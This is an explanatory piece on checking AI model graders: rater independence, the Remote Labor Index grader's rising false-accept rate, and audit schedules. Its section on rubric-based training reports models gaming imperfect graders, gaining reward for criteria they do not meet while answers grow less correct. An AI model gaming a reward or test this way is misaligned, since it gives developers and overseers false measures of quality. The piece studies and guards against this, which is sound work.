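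Disagreeing with a model isn't in itself a sign of good judgement. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, medical teachers classified exam questions by the kind of thinking they required. When the teachers disagreed with the AI, they were right only 29.4% of the time.

It is safest for raters to record their own verdict before they see the model's. Raters did this for *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a set of texts labelled with facts about the speaker, and an expert then reviewed the disagreements. In several cases the model had detected a clue that people had missed, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which suggested that the speaker was vegetarian. The organisers could use these clues and still keep the independent verdicts. When such labels are used to test a grader, the grader's verdict should be compared with the rater's first one, even if the rater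 later changes it for good reasons.

When one model grader escalates a case to a stronger one, the stronger model should likewise not see the weaker model's verdict. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) gave graders a random low score, presented as an earlier evaluation of the answer, and concluded that such scores compromise a grader's independence.

### HAS-Bench: code for states, a model for language

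*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses code and a model grader for different parts of the same task. In its 397 tasks, AI agents work with people played by a language model. In one, an agent has to rebook a traveller on the cheapest economy flights. Code can check which cabin the agent booked and whether it changed the booking without permission. GPT-4.1 grades what the code can't check, such as whether the agent's questions were necessary and whether it acted on the traveller's feedback.

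Grading safety requires both code and a model. On tasks where the agent must ask before acting, code compares the agent's actions with a list of actions that require approval. GPT-4.1 also reads every action in context and looks for less predictable problems, such as revealing private information to the wrong person.

The researchers designed an audit of 600 items to test GPT-4.1's grades. The items include 120 agent actions, half of them unsafe, and 90 requests for clarification. Two reviewers independently label each item using the same rubric as the model, and a third settles disagreements.

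Wu and colleagues describe this audit as a plan and report no agreement figures. They don't specify that the reviewers must work without seeing GPT-4.1's grades. People checked 79 of the benchmark's scenarios and approved 91% of them, but this check tested whether the tasks were realistic and workable, not whether the grades were right. An audit should report results separately for each agent, because GPT-4.1 is one of the five models it grades.

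### No More Marking: models and teachers on the same scale

No More Marking, a British company, has used both models and teachers to assess school writing since 2025. It first asked a model to give each piece a mark, but some of the marks were baffling. Now the model reads two pieces and chooses the better one, and a statistical procedure turns thousands of these choices into scores on a scale from about 300 to 700. The company recommends that teachers make 10% of the comparisons, which is enough for them to see every piece twice.

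No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes an assessment of about 70,000 pieces by pupils aged 11 to 14 at 177 schools. Teachers made 133,983 comparisons, and the AI agreed with 83% of them. Most disagreements were small. Only 324 of them, or 0.24% of the teachers' decisions, involved two pieces more than 80 points apart.

In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon report that two people agree about 85% of the time, two percentage points more often than the AI agrees with a teacher. That gap understates how much the AI could improve. No More Marking's *Can you find the AI howler?* explains that the company compares each teacher's choice with the AI's final scale, which averages many AI judgements. By the calculation used for TASTE, a perfect scale would agree with individual teachers about 92% of the time. Agreement also depends on the subject,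 and Research Schools Network reports 77% for a trial in history.

The company reviewed the largest disagreements and attributed all of them to human error, such as pressing the wrong button or being put off by bad handwriting. This is plausible, since the AI can produce a typed transcript of hard-to-read handwriting. But the company sells the service, and reviewing only disagreements can't reveal mistakes that teachers and the AI share. Christodoulou and Wheadon acknowledge that the AI still struggles with unusual responses and that pupils may learn to write for it.

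Some support comes from outside the company. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) used 32,534 answers from mock GCSEs, which are practice for the exams that English pupils take at about 16. Two examiners marked each answer, and the best models agreed with the examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with each other. These results are much better than OpRaise's for university essays, so a model's success on one kind of exam may not carry over to another.

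A scale built from comparisons can't show whether the best piece deserves full marks. No More Marking developed a second system to solve this and tried it on mock English GCSEs at 14 schools in summer 2026. As *Double Marker* explains, AI comparisons rank each school's answers, and comparisons among a 20% sample from every school put all the schools on one scale. Teachers then mark a selection of answers with the official mark scheme, without seeing the AI's marks, and the system adjusts the scale to fit the teachers' marks. If a teacher's mark is very different from the AI's, a senior marker decides.

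Each teacher marks the equivalent of six or seven scripts, so a department of eight would supply about 50. That may be enough to adjust the scale of the model's scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that 30 to 100 human-marked essays were enough to correct most of the error that such an adjustment can remove. It also found that two models whose scores correlated equally well with human scores could differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays.

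No More Marking considers the pilot a success and reports that heads of department found the marks accurate, but it gives no error rates. The adjustment corrects the general level of the marks, but not every unusual script. A senior marker sees an answer only if a teacher has marked it and disagreed strongly with the AI, and teachers don't mark most answers. A second random sample, marked after the adjustment and not used to make it, would show how often the final marks are wrong.

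## How a tested grader goes wrong later

Testing a grader on a random sample shows how accurate it is on the batch of work the sample came from. Later work may contain different mistakes, and the grader can do much worse on it even if nobody has changed the grader. This happened to a model grader built for the Remote Labor Index, a freelance-work benchmark from the research non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI.

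### Freelance projects judged by people

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects that professionals had completed, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include architecture, video, audio and data analysis, and took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours. One client wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voice-over the client supplied.

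An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Three raters compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether it is at least as good, meaning that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but found that work could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

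The raters agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when almost every project fails. No agent in the 2025 study passed more than 2.5% of the projects, and two raters who each passed a random 3% would agree 94.2% of the time. The raters also knew which version was the professional's, which may have made them stricter with the other one. Still, they examined the files themselves, and the benchmark uses their majority verdict as its reference label.

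A rater takes 11.4 minutes on average to reach a verdict, so three raters need about 137 hours to judge one agent's 240 projects. A reliable model grader would save most of that time.

### A grader that almost tripled the score

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, describes an attempt to build one. The grader is an agent based on a leading model. It opens both versions in real applications, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. To set its strictness, the researchers used four earlier models: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max. People had passed 3.3% of these models' work overall, and the researchers chose the threshold that made the grader's overall rate match. They then applied the same grader to two newer models:

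| | Passed by people | Passed by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) |

The close match on the earlier models was not good evidence of accuracy, because the researchers had tuned the threshold to produce it. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's leaderboard, gives human-judged success rates between about 2% and 4% for each of the four models, or roughly 32 successes in 960 attempts overall. A grader that passed 29 attempts would have come close to that total even if all 29 should have failed.

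The Center for AI Safety doesn't report how many of the grader's individual verdicts were wrong, but the totals set limits. Suppose the grader recognised all 15 of GPT-5.5's good projects. The other 28 that it passed must then be false accepts. People had rejected 225 projects, so the grader's false-accept rate, the share of bad work that it passes, was at least

28 / 225 = 12.4%

For Opus 4.8, the same calculation gives a false-accept rate of at least 25 / 220 = 11.4%. The grader passed only about 3% of the earlier models' work, so even if every one of those passes was wrong, its false-accept rate on them was at most 3.0 / 96.7 = 3.1%. The rate therefore rose at least fourfold between the earlier models and GPT-5.5, far too much to be chance.

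### Why a correction would have made things worse

The correction formula for sensitivity and specificity assumes that a grader's error rates stay the same. Suppose that on the earlier models the grader had passed 20 of the 32 good projects and 9 of the 928 bad ones, which is consistent with the 3% total. Its sensitivity would be 62.5% and its false-accept rate 1%. Applied to GPT-5.5, the formula gives

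(0.179 − 0.010) / (0.625 − 0.010) = 27%

The raw score was almost three times too high, and the correction made it more than four times too high. Other combinations of error rates would also fit the 3% total, but none brings the estimate below about 19%. Prediction-powered inference also fails if the labels come only from the earlier models. The grader's rate on those models was about 0.3 points too low, so the method would add 0.3 points to GPT-5.5's score.

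The formula still works when the share of good outputs changes. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, half of the new outputs were good, and the formula remained unbiased as the share in the calibration set varied from 25% to 75%. They justified assuming fixed error rates by noting that evaluators normally use the same grader and instructions for both sets.

On the Remote Labor Index, the share of good work roughly doubled between the earlier models and GPT-5.5. The formula can account for that change, but not for the fourfold rise in the false-accept rate that occurred with the same grader and threshold. Separate error rates for different groups of outputs would have helped only if the researchers could identify the kind of output the grader wrongly accepted and the earlier models had already produced enough of it.

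### What changed

According to the Center for AI Safety, judging this work takes computer skills that agents still lack. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A grader has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry to notice this.

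This explains how a grader can miss a fault, but it doesn't fully explain why the error rate rose, because the same grader presumably operated the software no better when it judged the earlier models. The earlier models' failures were probably easier to see. In the 2025 study, 17.6% of the agents' deliverables had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete. One typical failure was a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, which a grader can reject without video-editing skill.

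A change in the mix of failures alone would be enough to produce the effect. For example, a grader might pass 1% of crude failures and 30% of polished ones. If polished failures grow from 5% to 40% of all failures, the overall false-accept rate rises from 2.5% to 12.6%, even though the grader's accuracy on each kind hasn't changed.

The way the agents worked may also have contributed. In the July runs, a second agent reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer approved it or the money ran out. The grader inspects work similarly. Bad work that reached the grader had therefore often passed a similar review, and its remaining faults may have been ones that such reviewers tend to miss. The Center for AI Safety did not test this explanation. Self-preference is a less likely cause, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 come from rival companies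 and the grader overrated both.

### Ranking models and stating a level

Despite these errors, the grader ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.90, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The Center for AI Safety concludes that such a grader is useful for tracking relative progress but can't replace people for measuring absolute capability.

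Even for relative progress, the grader's ranking of the models was more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. Opus 4.8 succeeded about six times as often as the earlier models by the grader's scores, but two and a half times as often by the human scores.

The grader also only narrowly preserved the order of the two newest models. People passed five more of Opus 4.8's projects than of GPT-5.5's. The grader added 28 projects to GPT-5.5's total and 25 to Opus 4.8's, which reduced Opus 4.8's lead to two. Three more false accepts for GPT-5.5 would have reversed the order. A ranking is reliable only when the grader's errors inflate every model's score by about the same amount, or when the true differences are large. An evaluator can state a model's absolute level only if the grader's errors are small or someone has measured them on that model.

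Dividing later scores by three would not be a safe remedy either. In November 2026, Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, reported that Anthropic's comparisons gave its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, an automation rate of 41.3%. Suppose that figure is right and that a grader passes 12.4% of the bad work and 70% of the good. It would report

0.413 × 0.70 + 0.587 × 0.124 = 36%

The same kind of grader that greatly overrated GPT-5.5 could therefore underrate a much better model, because that model would produce less bad work for the grader to wrongly pass and more good work for it to wrongly fail.

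### When the grader's score becomes the target

As far as the Center for AI Safety reports, nobody had trained GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 to score well with this grader. When developers train a model on a grader's verdicts, the training rewards false accepts and so changes the grader's mix of mistakes. This is a case of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target.

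An early measurement comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a fixed "gold" model in place of human annotators, and trained models to score well with an imperfect imitation of it. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of how far training had moved the model from its starting point, so each further gain took more training. Past a certain point, more training lowered the gold score.

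Rubrics don't prevent this. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions, using a model grader's rubric verdicts as the reward. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers by the same rubric, but their grades weren't used in training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training grader had newly begun to credit and counted those for which all three stronger models rejected the credit.

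| | Trained with GPT-4o-mini as grader | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's agreement with the panel before training (medical) | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| New credits that the panel rejected (medical) | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that the panel rejected (science) | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| Score of the medical model on HealthBench | Peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of the gain by step 450 | Still improving at the end |

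With the weaker grader, training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. A developer who tested GPT-4o-mini on the untrained model's answers would have found that it agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria, and might have considered that good enough. Part of the later rise in rejected credits may have occurred because real improvements ran out, leaving mistakes as a larger share of the new credits. But the fall on HealthBench shows that the model's answers did get worse.

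The better grader greatly reduced these false credits, but a second problem remained. When the panel of three models compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric it preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points and lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Model graders' usual bias toward longer answers can't explain the preference for the original model, because its answers were much shorter.

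The rubrics probably contributed. In a sample of them, about 90% of the points rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation and did not test whether different weights would prevent the decline.

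They also trained only once per configuration. *MetaRubric* (2026) supports their main result with another small model, Qwen3-8B, and a newer grader, GPT-5.4-mini. Training reward rose while the answers met less of the rubric according to stronger graders, and some of the reward was for criteria whose required content was entirely missing from the answers.

All of these experiments used models instead of people as the standard. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel matched human graders about as well as human graders match one another in similar tests, so its verdicts are reasonable evidence, but it could share blind spots with the training grader. Quick human approval is not a perfect check either, since training made wrong answers more persuasive to human evaluators in Wen and colleagues' earlier study.

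### Warning signs and when to retest

A sudden rise in one model family's scores is a reason to check its outputs, but it doesn't prove that the grader has failed. In July, people scored Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, almost twice the score of Opus 4.8. That real improvement brought Fable 5 close to the grader's incorrect score for GPT-5.5, so a developer with only the grader's scores could not have told the improvement from the error.

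The quickest check is to have people judge some of the new model's passes. At least 28 of the 43 GPT-5.5 projects that the grader passed were bad, so a random sample of 20 would have included about 13 or more bad ones. Three raters could have judged those 20 in about 11 hours. To estimate the model's true score, people also need to judge a sample of the projects that the grader failed.

A widening gap between the grader's results and those of a regular random audit is more direct evidence, but the measured gap has a margin of error. For example, the grader for customer-service chatbot B overstated the chatbot's pass rate by 6 points, and an audit of 200 replies would measure that gap only to within about 6 points either way. A change of less than about 8 points between two such audits could be chance. A company that wants to detect smaller changes needs to run larger audits or combine several.

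A grader needs a different test when the company behind its model replaces that model with a new version, or when a developer edits the grader's instructions. Evaluators should record the exact version, and run the old and new graders on the same labelled outputs before they compare scores across the change. They should leave out of this test any labels they used to edit the instructions. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a grader tuned on ten cases fitted those ten better than it fitted human judgement in general.

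Retesting a grader on old labelled outputs won't show whether newer outputs have changed. If the Center for AI Safety had retested its grader on the four earlier models every week, it would have got about 3% each time. Only labels on the new models' work could reveal the problem.

| What has happened | What to do |
|---|---|
| The grader's model or instructions have changed | Run both versions on the existing labelled outputs, and rescore the older models |
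| There is a new model to grade, or agents have new tools or a new reviewing step | Collect new human labels on random passes and random fails before publishing a level |
| One model family's score has jumped | Have people judge a sample of its passes first, then some fails |
| Developers are training a model on the grader's verdicts | Audit saved versions of the model throughout training, with people or a grader that has no part in the training |
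| Nothing obvious has changed | Keep a small random audit running at fixed intervals |

Training needs the most frequent audits because the training reward doesn't show when to stop. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the reward was highest at or very near the end, even where the panel's score had peaked much earlier. They also tested a warning sign that needs no outside grader. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In every run, this likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer could use it to decide when to run a proper audit.

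New labels should include plenty of the best outputs. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the result of training depends mainly on how accurately the reward separates the best answers. A calibration set from weaker models contains few such answers. For example, the four models used to tune the Remote Labor Index grader produced only about 32 acceptable projects in total. If there is no time to collect new labels, evaluators can still publish the grader's ranking, as long as the gaps between models are large and they state that nobody has checked the grader on the newest models.
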